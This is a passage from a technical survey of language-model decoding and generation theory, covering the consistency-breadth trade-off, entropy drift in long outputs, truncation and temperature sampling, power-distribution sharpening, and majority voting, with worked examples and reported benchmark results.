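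*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) turned this into a general theorem. The paper defines a generator as consistent if it stops producing invalid strings as the data grow, and as having breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string it has not seen. For most collections of languages, no generator in a large class that includes next-token predictors can have both properties. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) independently proved similar negative results, and *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extended them to every formal definition of breadth considered in earlier work.

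Breadth plays much the same role here as generative calibration does in the bound on hallucination. Both require a model to cover valid statements it has never seen, and a model that cannot distinguish those from invalid statements covers invalid ones too. Kalavasis and colleagues mention a model whose only output is "I am a language model". It never hallucinates, but like the model that always abstains, it achieves this by giving up breadth.

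The conflict is less severe if partial coverage is enough. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) shows that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors and still cover a positive fraction of the language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) examines how large that fraction can be, using two different notions of density. Kalavasis and colleagues show that consistency and breadth are both achievable for any countable collection of languages if the learner also sees invalid strings labelled as invalid. Pretraining text carries no such labels, but post-training can supply them because raters and automatic checks mark some responses as wrong.

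### Where the theorems stop

The bounds on hallucination apply to arbitrary facts, and many falsehoods have other causes. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, as expected for facts that appear many times in the data. But references to books and articles also appear many times, on publishers' pages, in indexes and on authors' websites, and models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the reason, since a network must store a vast number of such details in its parameters. If so, a better architecture or a searchable database could remove the errors without loss of calibration.

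Some errors occur because a model represents the problem badly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which hide the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found one D. The singleton rate would not have predicted either answer.

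The theorems also assume training data without errors. Real corpora contain misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which base models repeat, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to push error rates above the bound. The original setting also has one fact per document and no partial patterns among the facts. In real data, a person's meals are easier to guess if they eat at the same café every day. Kalai and Vempala concede that these differences might instead lower the minimum rate of hallucination.

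A larger corpus won't necessarily eliminate the problem. In data that follow a power law, such as word frequencies, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays roughly constant as the sample grows.

A model has to have a small $\delta$ only if it stays close to the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that cannot hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system is badly miscalibrated as a model of human text. Post-training can move a language model some way towards such a system, because post-training doesn't have to minimise log loss on text, but it can also move the model towards always answering "3 July".

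## Temperature, truncation and the quality of long text

A model that writes a thousand-word essay makes more than a thousand draws from its next-token distribution, and each draw becomes part of the context for the next. Text sampled from a base model's unmodified distribution, at a temperature of 1 with no tokens removed, usually starts well and then gets worse. Lowering the temperature or truncating the distribution helps, but either change makes the model worse at predicting human text.

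### How errors accumulate

In pretraining, a model predicts each next token from human text, but during generation its context increasingly consists of its own output. Suppose that at each step it gives 0.1% of its probability to tokens that no competent writer would use there. This adds only about 0.001 to its loss, but over 1,000 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one such token is 63%. The model then has to continue a text unlike those it learned from, so its predictions get worse and another bad token becomes more likely.

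In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) show a crude form of this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. They mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Once the model draws a word that never followed the previous four in its training data, the new context is also missing from that data, so the next word can come only from the uniform distribution. One sample begins as a medical sentence and ends with "exchanged Volvo compositionsbackground prostate".

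Entropy calibration gives a way to measure the decline. For the token at position $t$, compare the model's entropy on its own text with its loss on human text:

$$H_t = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model text}}[-\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})], \qquad L_t = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}[-\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})]$$

Entropy calibration only requires the model's entropy $H_t$ and log loss $L_t$ to have the same total over the passage, $\sum_t H_t = \sum_t L_t$. If the model accumulates no error, they should also stay close at every position. Braverman and colleagues found that $H_t$ rises as the text gets longer. GPT-2 was the worst of their four models, but the three older models showed the same pattern, with higher perplexities on their own text than on human text (93.1 against 58.3, 49.4 against 29.8, and 34.7 against 28.1).

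A low loss doesn't rule this out. Suppose a model's loss is within $\varepsilon$ per token of the best possible. Braverman and colleagues prove that, once a little uniform noise is mixed in to exclude vanishing probabilities, the gap per token over $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $M$ is at most

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 1,000 tokens, the bound is 48. A single token's entropy can't exceed $\log 50{,}000 = 10.8$, so the bound allows any amount of drift. They also show that no better worst-case bound exists.

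### Why larger models improve so slowly

Cao and colleagues tested whether the problem shrinks with scale, using 19 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia) with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human text and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The texts were Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit forum and solutions to programming contests, with 5,000 examples of each. The models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly with position, while their entropy on their own text rose. Entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones for articles and stories, but more slowly in the larger models for code.

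Cao and colleagues explain this with a toy model. It learns token frequencies from $m$ samples of a power law, in which the $i$-th most common token has a probability proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. It generates text normally until it draws a token that it saw only once in training. From then on it samples from a "derailed" distribution whose entropy is higher by a constant $C$. If $q$ is the small chance of drawing such a token at each step, then

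$$H_t \approx H_0 + q\,t\,C, \qquad q \propto m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

Entropy therefore grows linearly, with a slope set by the singleton rate, which also limits how truthful a calibrated model can be. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, as it is for words in ordinary prose, $q$ hardly falls as the corpus grows, because new rare tokens keep appearing.

| Text | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Fitted, Llama 2 and Pythia | Fitted, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
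|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.10, cutting the calibration error to a tenth takes $10^{10}$ times as much data. At −0.13 it would take about 50 million times as much, and at −0.33 about a thousand times as much.

Theory and measurement agree only loosely. The formula assumes an infinite vocabulary, which requires $\alpha$ to be above 1, so the positive exponent for Wikipedia means little more than "close to zero". The theory also concerns the amount of data, whereas the fits use the number of parameters, on the assumption that the two grow together. Cao and colleagues say that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship firmly. They suspect that the newer families do better because their developers finish pretraining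 on cleaner, less varied text.

### Cutting off the tail

If rare tokens derail a model, an obvious remedy is to never sample them. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's. Each method then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the leading tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.04, with the last 0.04 spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. Top-k with $k = 2$ keeps two tokens, top-p with $p = 0.9$ keeps three, and min-p with a fraction of 0.05 keeps four.

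Hewitt and colleagues see truncation as undoing a side effect of training. The log loss on a word goes to infinity as the model's probability for it goes to zero, so a model does best to leave some probability on every word in case it turns up. They describe the result, in an admittedly idealised way, as a mixture:

$$p(y) = \lambda\, p^*(y) + (1-\lambda)\, u(y)$$

Here $p^*$ is the distribution of human text, $u$ is nearly uniform, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.98 and only three words fit, with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model gives them 0.49, 0.294 and 0.196, and spreads the other 2% over the whole vocabulary. Top-p with $p = 0.9$ keeps exactly those three words, and rescaling restores their true probabilities. In this case the truncated model is closer to human text than the untruncated model.

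In other contexts, the same setting removes good words. If two words fit, with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04, top-p at 0.9 removes the second, even though a writer would use it one time in 25. Hewitt and colleagues report that after "Donald" at the start of a document, the large version of GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation. Truncation thus corrects the excess probability on bad words but introduces another miscalibration by giving some good words zero probability.

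An alternative, η-sampling, removes a word only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold and a second threshold that drops when many words are plausible. Human readers found long documents generated with it more plausible than those generated with top-p.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often truncation would remove the word a human writer chose, using five open models on human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news. Top-k cut 18% of these words at $k = 10$ and 8% at $k = 50$, and top-p at 0.9 cut about 8%. The cut words were disproportionately content words. Rules with a probability floor, including η-sampling, cut only 4 to 5% at their most permissive settings.

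The figures from Garcés Arias and colleagues also complicate the smoothing account. In one comparison, top-p at 0.9 excluded about 8% of the models' probability and 8.8% of the words the writers had chosen, and the two figures were similarly close under the other rules. If the tail were mostly surplus left by training, writers would choose words from it less often than the models predict. The total probability in the tail seems about right, though the models may still assign it to the wrong rare words, as with the unknown birthdays. The researchers caution that the match does not show that the models are calibrated.

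### What the repair costs

Truncation makes log loss on human text infinite, because it gives zero probability to some words that people use. Lowering the temperature raises the loss less. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 and found that each reduction lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text. This makes sense, because pretraining has already adjusted token probabilities to keep this loss low. The temperature at which entropy matched the loss was similar for models of different sizes.

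Loss on human text can serve as an indirect measure of diversity, since a model can keep it low only by giving some probability to everything people write. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) measures diversity more directly, through precision (how much of the output resembles the data) and recall (how much of the data's variety the model can produce). Lowering the temperature raised precision in all but one of the setups, but always reduced recall. For stories and code, raising the temperature above 1 increased recall little or not at all before recall began to fall.

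Too little entropy also produces bad text, but of a different kind from too much. Cao and colleagues print samples from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. One with an entropy of 0.55 per token lists tropical storms whose names run through the alphabet, and one with 0.07 reproduces a Wikipedia article about an episode of *The Office*. Samples with an entropy near 2.5 read well, and one at 7.6 is a string of symbols and fragments of code.

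At a temperature of 0, repetition can become endless, because greedy decoding cannot leave a loop once the repeated phrase is the most probable continuation. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, asked 35 open models questions about long sets of documents. With 128,000 tokens of documents, 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers ran on to the length limit at a temperature of 0, compared with 2% at a temperature of 1.

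Instruction tuning involves a similar trade-off. Cao and colleagues found that it lowers entropy, excessively so in the largest models, and raises the loss on human text. The lower entropy helps explain why chatbots can write long, coherent answers while their base models lose coherence. The effect of size varied across model families. Tuning also seemed to worsen Llama 3's calibration, though Cao and colleagues suspect a problem with the tokenizer settings.

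Even tuned models write worse if they continue for long enough. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made ten models write 16,000 tokens by disabling the token that ends a text. At a temperature of 1, a model acting as judge scored the openings at about 5 out of 10 and the final stretches at about 2.5, whichever truncation rule was used. One rule, top-nσ, typically left only one candidate token per step, so sampling rare tokens can't explain the whole decline. Preventing the models from stopping probably explains some of it. In a separate test where models could stop, 90 to 93% of their long pieces stayed coherent throughout.

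### When the temperature goes above 1

Most software applies the temperature before truncating. A high temperature flattens the distribution, so top-p keeps many more tokens to reach its target probability. At one step of a story by Llama-3.1-8B, Roush and colleagues found that top-p at 0.9 kept 4 tokens at a temperature of 1 and 51,845 at a temperature of 2. Top-nσ kept 3 at both temperatures. It keeps the tokens whose scores lie within $n$ standard deviations of the highest score, and raising the temperature shrinks the standard deviation and the gaps between scores by the same factor.

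At a temperature of 2, coding agents built on Qwen3.5-9B fixed 51 of 100 software issues with top-nσ and none with top-p. At a temperature of 1, the rules performed about equally well. Several other rules also stopped collapsing when the researchers truncated before applying the temperature.

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models on ten-option exam questions. Without truncation, six of them lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six fragile models became incoherent. The share of their responses that hit the length limit or never gave an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share that gave a wrong answer did not rise. The best truncation rule brought their accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. In the seven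 robust models, no rule improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, so truncation seems to raise accuracy mainly by preventing incoherence.

### Calibrating without a higher loss

In principle, a model can be entropy calibrated without any increase in its loss. Braverman and colleagues prove this by applying the temperature to whole passages, a form of the sharpening discussed in the next section. Define

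$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1+\alpha}}{Z_\alpha}, \qquad Z_\alpha = \sum_{y} p(y)^{1+\alpha}$$

and choose the $\alpha$ that gives the lowest loss on human text. That loss is $-(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}[\log p(y)] + \log Z_\alpha$. At its minimum the slope is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}[-\log p(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[-\log p(y)]$$

Multiplying both sides by $1+\alpha$ and adding $\log Z_\alpha$ turns the left side into the new model's loss and the right side into its entropy, so the new model is calibrated. Its loss can't be higher than the original's, because setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives back the original model.

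The obstacle is $Z_\alpha$, a sum over every possible passage. For passages of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum has about $10^{4699}$ terms. Ordinary temperature avoids this sum by adjusting one token at a time, but it ignores how probable the continuations of each token are.

Cao and colleagues avoid the sum by estimating where each token leads:

$$\tilde p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{1+\alpha_t}\, e^{-\alpha_t H_{\text{future}}(y_{\leq t})}$$

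Here $H_{\text{future}}$ is the entropy of the rest of the passage if the model chooses that token. When $\alpha_t$ is positive, a token that tends to lead to gibberish loses probability even if it looks likely now. The procedure starts at the last position and works backwards, choosing each $\alpha_t$ and then training predictors of future entropy for the position before. If those predictors have an error of at most $\delta$, and each $\alpha_t$ is tuned until the slope of the loss is at most $\varepsilon$, then the new model's loss is no higher than the original's and

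$$|\text{entropy} - \text{loss}| \leq 2T\delta + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+\alpha_t)\,\varepsilon$$

The theorem assumes that a learning algorithm can predict future entropy accurately, which is plausible but untested. The procedure also needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. For 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 51 million predictors, each trained on data from repeated sampling. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical but offer it as evidence that the trade-off is avoidable.

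Approximations that need less computation look only a few tokens ahead. In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, Ahmed and Singh (2026) use bounds on future entropy to rule out most candidates and estimate it only for the handful that remain. AI judges preferred the resulting stories and summaries to those from top-k, top-p and min-p, and the method also did better on school mathematics problems. Ahmed and Singh say the method suppresses both gibberish and repetition. But for a given $\alpha$, their weighting factor, $e^{-\alpha H}$, either always falls or always rises with entropy, so it can penalise only one of the two.

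### Fluent text and true text

A passage can have the right amount of entropy and still be false. In one of the well-written samples from Qwen2.5, a television show first airs on 13 August 2014 and has a showcase "the following evening on August 19".

Whether a lower temperature reduces factual errors depends on how the model spreads probability across possible answers. Suppose that, on many questions, a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. Greedy decoding is right 70% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 is right only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, because it sometimes draws the less likely answer. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays, changing the temperature doesn't help. Temperature also has little effect when nearly all the probability is already on one answer, whether or not that answer is true.

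Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, asked five models factual questions at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, with some of the smaller models losing over 60%. But the study included only questions that each model had answered correctly at a temperature of zero, so accuracy could only fall, and the test could not show whether sampling sometimes corrects a wrong answer.

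Tests without this selection mostly find little change between temperatures of 0 and 1. In *MemoReason* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy on questions with factual content fell from 69.7% at a temperature of 0 to 68.8% at 1. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how closely answers resembled reference answers. Most models' scores changed by at most 0.02, but Falcon-7B's fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. Free-form writing may be more sensitive to temperature. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of molecules became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

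Roig's study included questions about people and things that did not appear in the documents, so any specific answer was an invention. Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, a temperature of 0 gave the fewest inventions in 47% of cases. Since the study tested four temperatures, zero would have come out best about a quarter of the time if temperature made no difference. The result therefore suggests a modest advantage for zero, with many exceptions, though Roig takes it as evidence against always using zero. The best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 points in overall accuracy with the shortest documents, whereas the best and worst models differed by more than 70.

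A low temperature also makes the remaining errors harder to notice. At a temperature of 1, a user who asks the same question more than once might get conflicting answers and suspect an error, but greedy decoding normally gives the same answer each time.

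## When sharpening makes answers more accurate and when it makes them worse

Concentrating a model's probabilities can make it right more often on questions with a definite answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong answers 0.1 each. The correct answer is three times as likely as any other, but a single sample is wrong 70% of the time. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) points out that this happens because the wrong answers together hold more probability. Squaring all eight probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the chance of a correct sample to 56%, and using the fourth power instead raises it to 92%.

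Sharpening moves probability towards the responses a model is already likely to give, which makes the model more certain whether or not those responses are right. It improves accuracy here because the model's most likely answer is right. If that answer were wrong, sharpening would make the model wrong more often.

### Sharpening whole responses

The power distribution raises the probability of each complete response to a power $\alpha$ and renormalises:

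$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ nothing changes, and as $\alpha$ grows, all the probability moves to the most likely response. Braverman and colleagues used the same operation to calibrate entropy. Their exponent appears as $1+\alpha$ in the previous section, but here the exponent is $\alpha$.

Sampling each token at a temperature of $1/\alpha$ differs from sharpening the distribution over whole responses. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show the difference with two-token responses. In a version of their example, a model gives "ab" a probability of 0.40, "ba" 0.30 and "bb" 0.30.

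| Response | Original | Power, $\alpha = 2$ | Temperature 0.5 | Power, $\alpha = 4$ | Temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| ba | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| bb | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

The most likely response is "ab", and the power distribution makes it more likely as the exponent increases. Lowering the temperature makes it less likely. At the first step, "b" has a total probability of 0.60, so a low temperature makes "b" even more likely, although both responses that start with "b" are less likely than "ab".

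The next-token probabilities of the power distribution show what the temperature leaves out:

$$p_\alpha(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^\alpha \; e^{-(\alpha - 1) H_\alpha(y_{\leq t})}$$

The first factor is ordinary temperature. In the second, $H_\alpha$ is the Rényi entropy of the rest of the response, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible continuations. In the example, "a" has only one possible continuation, so its entropy is zero, while "b" has two equally likely ones, so its entropy is $\log 2$ and its weight halves at $\alpha = 2$. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) derive an equivalent result for the odds between any two tokens. Cao and colleagues' correction for long text has the same form but uses ordinary entropy instead of Rényi entropy. Computing either entropy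 exactly is impractical, so methods for sampling from the power distribution are approximate.

### A calibrated model becomes more accurate and overconfident

Suppose that on each of many questions, a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three answers, and each answer corresponds to one response. The model is perfectly calibrated, so the first answer is right on half of the questions, the second on 30% and the third on 20%. If sharpening changes the probability of answer $i$ from $p_i$ to $q_i$, a sampled answer is right with probability $\sum_i p_i q_i$.

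| $\alpha$ | Samples that are right | Samples that give the top answer | Top answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Accuracy rises by 12 points because the model stops giving its less likely answers. It can't rise above 0.50, since sharpening never changes which answer comes first. Agreement among samples, often used as a measure of confidence, starts equal to the top answer's accuracy and ends 50 points above it. The tradeoff is worst between $\alpha = 4$ and the limit, where sharpening adds 3 points of accuracy and 13 points of unwarranted agreement.

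An operator who keeps the original probabilities can avoid this trade-off by always giving the top answer and reporting a confidence of 0.50. This keeps the accuracy gained from choosing the top answer without the overconfidence that comes from treating the sharpened frequencies as evidence.

### The gap that decides the outcome

Those averages combine opposite effects on individual questions. Sharpening raises the chance of sampling a correct answer from 0.5 to 1 when the top answer is right, but lowers it from 0.3 to 0 when the second answer is right and from 0.2 to 0 when the third is.

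For a single question, let $P(\alpha)$ be the chance that a response drawn from the power distribution is correct. Differentiating the definition gives

$$\frac{d\,p_\alpha(y)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(y)\,\bigl(\log p(y) - \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[\log p]\bigr)$$

A response therefore gains probability if its log-likelihood is above the current average and loses probability if it is below. Write $\mu_C$ and $\mu_I$ for the average log-likelihood of the correct and the incorrect responses under $p_\alpha$. Summing over the correct responses gives $P$ times the difference between $\mu_C$ and the overall average. The overall average is $P\mu_C + (1-P)\mu_I$, so

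$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\delta_s, \qquad \delta_s = \mu_C - \mu_I$$

The identity in this form comes from *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Tomihari and Sato had earlier written the derivative as the covariance between correctness and log-likelihood. The gap $\delta_s$ is positive when the model assigns higher likelihood, on average, to correct responses than to incorrect ones. It is unrelated to the $\delta$ in the bound on hallucination.

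A model can have a negative gap on a question that it usually gets right. Suppose it can produce six correct derivations, each with probability 0.1, and two flawed ones, each with probability 0.2, so it is right 60% of the time. Each correct derivation is half as likely as each flawed one, so $\delta_s = -\log 2 = -0.69$ at every $\alpha$, and the odds of a correct sample halve each time $\alpha$ goes up by one. Accuracy falls to 43% at $\alpha = 2$ and 16% at $\alpha = 4$. This can easily happen when the probability of being right is spread over many derivations and the probability of being wrong is concentrated in a few.

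The gap can also change sign as $\alpha$ grows. In the limit it depends only on the most likely correct response and the most likely wrong one, because the others have lost their probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore distinguish four cases by the sign of the gap at $\alpha = 1$ and in the limit. The first row below shows the question with seven wrong answers, and the last row shows the one with six correct derivations. In the second row, two correct responses have probability 0.25 each, one wrong response has 0.30, and twenty more wrong responses have 0.01 each. The third row uses the same probabilities as the second, with correct and wrong responses swapped.

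| Gap at $\alpha = 1$ | Gap in the limit | $P(1)$ | $P(2)$ | $P(4)$ | $P(8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Positive | Negative | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Negative | Positive | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Negative | Negative | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

In the second row, mild sharpening helps because it removes the unlikely wrong responses, but stronger sharpening makes the one likely mistake even more likely. The gap can change sign between the two ends, so its signs at the ends don't determine its sign in between.

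Real questions differ in much the same way. Xiao and colleagues sampled answers to 20 competition problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, at exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Of the five problems they plot, accuracy peaked at 16 for one, was already perfect at 2 for another, and peaked in between for the other three. The best single exponent for all 20 problems was 2, but accuracy was on average 13 points lower than with the best exponent for each problem.

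Tomihari and Sato tested the role of the gap more directly by scoring responses with invented rewards whose correlation with log-likelihood ranged from positive to negative. The gain from sharpening grew roughly in line with the covariance between reward and log-likelihood. They also sharpened a network with random weights. The network then assigned its responses a higher likelihood, but none of them was correct before or after sharpening.

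### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with a method from statistics called Metropolis–Hastings. The program writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25. Then it picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version $y'$ or the old version $y$. It accepts the new one with probability

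$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')^\alpha \; r(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha \; r(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

where $r(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ from $y$. The sum over all responses cancels in the ratio, so nobody has to compute it. After ten such attempts the program adds the next block. With $\alpha = 4$, a typical answer takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

They compared this with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, which they used to train the same models on mathematics problems with known answers. The tests were MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers). These are the percentages correct for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

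| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and science and beat it on programming, without training or an answer key. This is good evidence that base models already give correct solutions more probability than ordinary sampling reveals. But low temperature alone produced two-thirds to four-fifths of power sampling's improvement over ordinary sampling, with almost no extra computation.

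On HumanEval, power sampling beat GRPO by 59.8 points with Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. This is the most striking figure in the paper but also the least informative, because much of the lead reflects a GRPO training run that went wrong. The run lowered the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

Later measurements suggest a smaller advantage over low temperature. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, reran the comparison on five models with slightly different settings. For Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, the advantage shrank from 9.8 points to 2.5, mainly because low temperature scored much higher than before. On GPQA, the original sampler scored between 0.7 points below low temperature and 1.2 points above it.

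Zhou and colleagues think that random rewriting is inefficient because it usually starts too late. If the first few lines of a proof set up an induction, rewriting from a later point only rewords the same induction. Their sampler rewrites from positions where the model's next-token entropy jumps, which tend to be where the solution could go in different directions. On MATH500, continuations from positions with the largest jumps led to more varied final answers than those from positions with the smallest. The sampler beat low-temperature sampling by 0.3 to 2.4 points on GPQA and by 1.5 to 6.7 points on harder problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest.

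Power sampling can also do much worse than sampling at a low temperature. Xiao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 43.0% on GPQA at a low temperature and 34.5% with power sampling. Their method adjusts $\alpha$ for each question. Since the correct answer is unknown when the model is in use, the method raises $\alpha$ when the answers that most samples agree on also have higher log-likelihood. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 74.8% to 81.4%, but it also takes a final vote among its samples, so the gain doesn't come from the choice of $\alpha$ alone.

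### Whether the power distribution explains the gains

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that existing samplers never get close to the power distribution. One of them, Power-SMC, generates many responses in parallel, weights them by likelihood, and periodically replaces low-weight responses with copies of high-weight ones. In a run with 64 responses, the effective sample size fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and by the end all the responses shared one of six beginnings. Changing $\alpha$, which is supposed to control the likelihood of the outputs, had little effect on it.

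A cruder method did almost as well as Power-SMC. It generates 16 responses at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and duplicates them. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers work by searching for likely responses. This weakens the theory behind power sampling more than it weakens the results, which still show that likely responses are often correct.

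Talwar and colleagues tested the power distribution directly by fine-tuning models to match it at $\alpha = 4$. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this gave the best results of any method they tried, scoring 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% for low temperature. With Phi-3.5-mini, it added 1.9 points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. They took this as a sign that sharpening needs a good starting model. That fits the identity for $dP/d\alpha$, but they compared only three models. Apart from the 41.0% result, no method beat low temperature on GPQA by more than 1.4 points, and several did worse.

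The third model, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed into very short answers. If each token has an average log-probability of −0.3, another hundred tokens multiply the likelihood of a response by $e^{-30}$. In ordinary sampling, the huge number of possible long responses offsets this penalty. At $\alpha = 4$ the penalty becomes $e^{-120}$, which is too large for their number to offset. A sampler that matched its target distribution could therefore give worse answers than one that only approximated it. Instruction tuning seems to protect a model from this collapse by teaching it how long an answer should be.

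### Voting on the answer

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several responses and picks the most common final answer. It also favours outputs to which the model assigns high probability, but it adds up all the derivations that reach the same answer before comparing. In the example with six correct derivations, suppose the two flawed ones agree on the same wrong answer. The correct answer then has 60% of the probability and the wrong one 40%, so with enough samples the correct answer wins the vote, even though the power distribution would make it very unlikely.

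Voting also keeps the calibration that sharpening destroys. On the questions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a vote among many ordinary samples picks the top answer and is right half the time, which is the best that sharpening can do. That answer still gets about half the votes, so its vote share is a calibrated measure of confidence.

Combining the two methods can undo the advantage. At $\alpha = 2$ the six correct derivations hold only 43% of the probability, so the wrong answer wins the vote. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found the same problem in practice. They drew eight responses per question from each of three models and compared a plain vote with one that weights each response by $p(y)^{\alpha - 1}$, which imitates sampling from the power distribution. The table gives their results, in percent, for olympiad-style mathematics (LiveAoPSBench)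 and university physics (PHYSICS) at $\alpha = 4$.

| Test and model | One sample | Plain vote | Power-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics, Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 |
| Physics, Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 |
| Physics, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 |
| Physics, Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 |

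The plain vote always beat a single sample, and the power-weighted vote always did worse than the plain one. With Nemotron, the power-weighted vote did worse than a single random sample. But power weighting helped two of the three models on programming tasks, where the researchers measured how similar programs were instead of matching answers.

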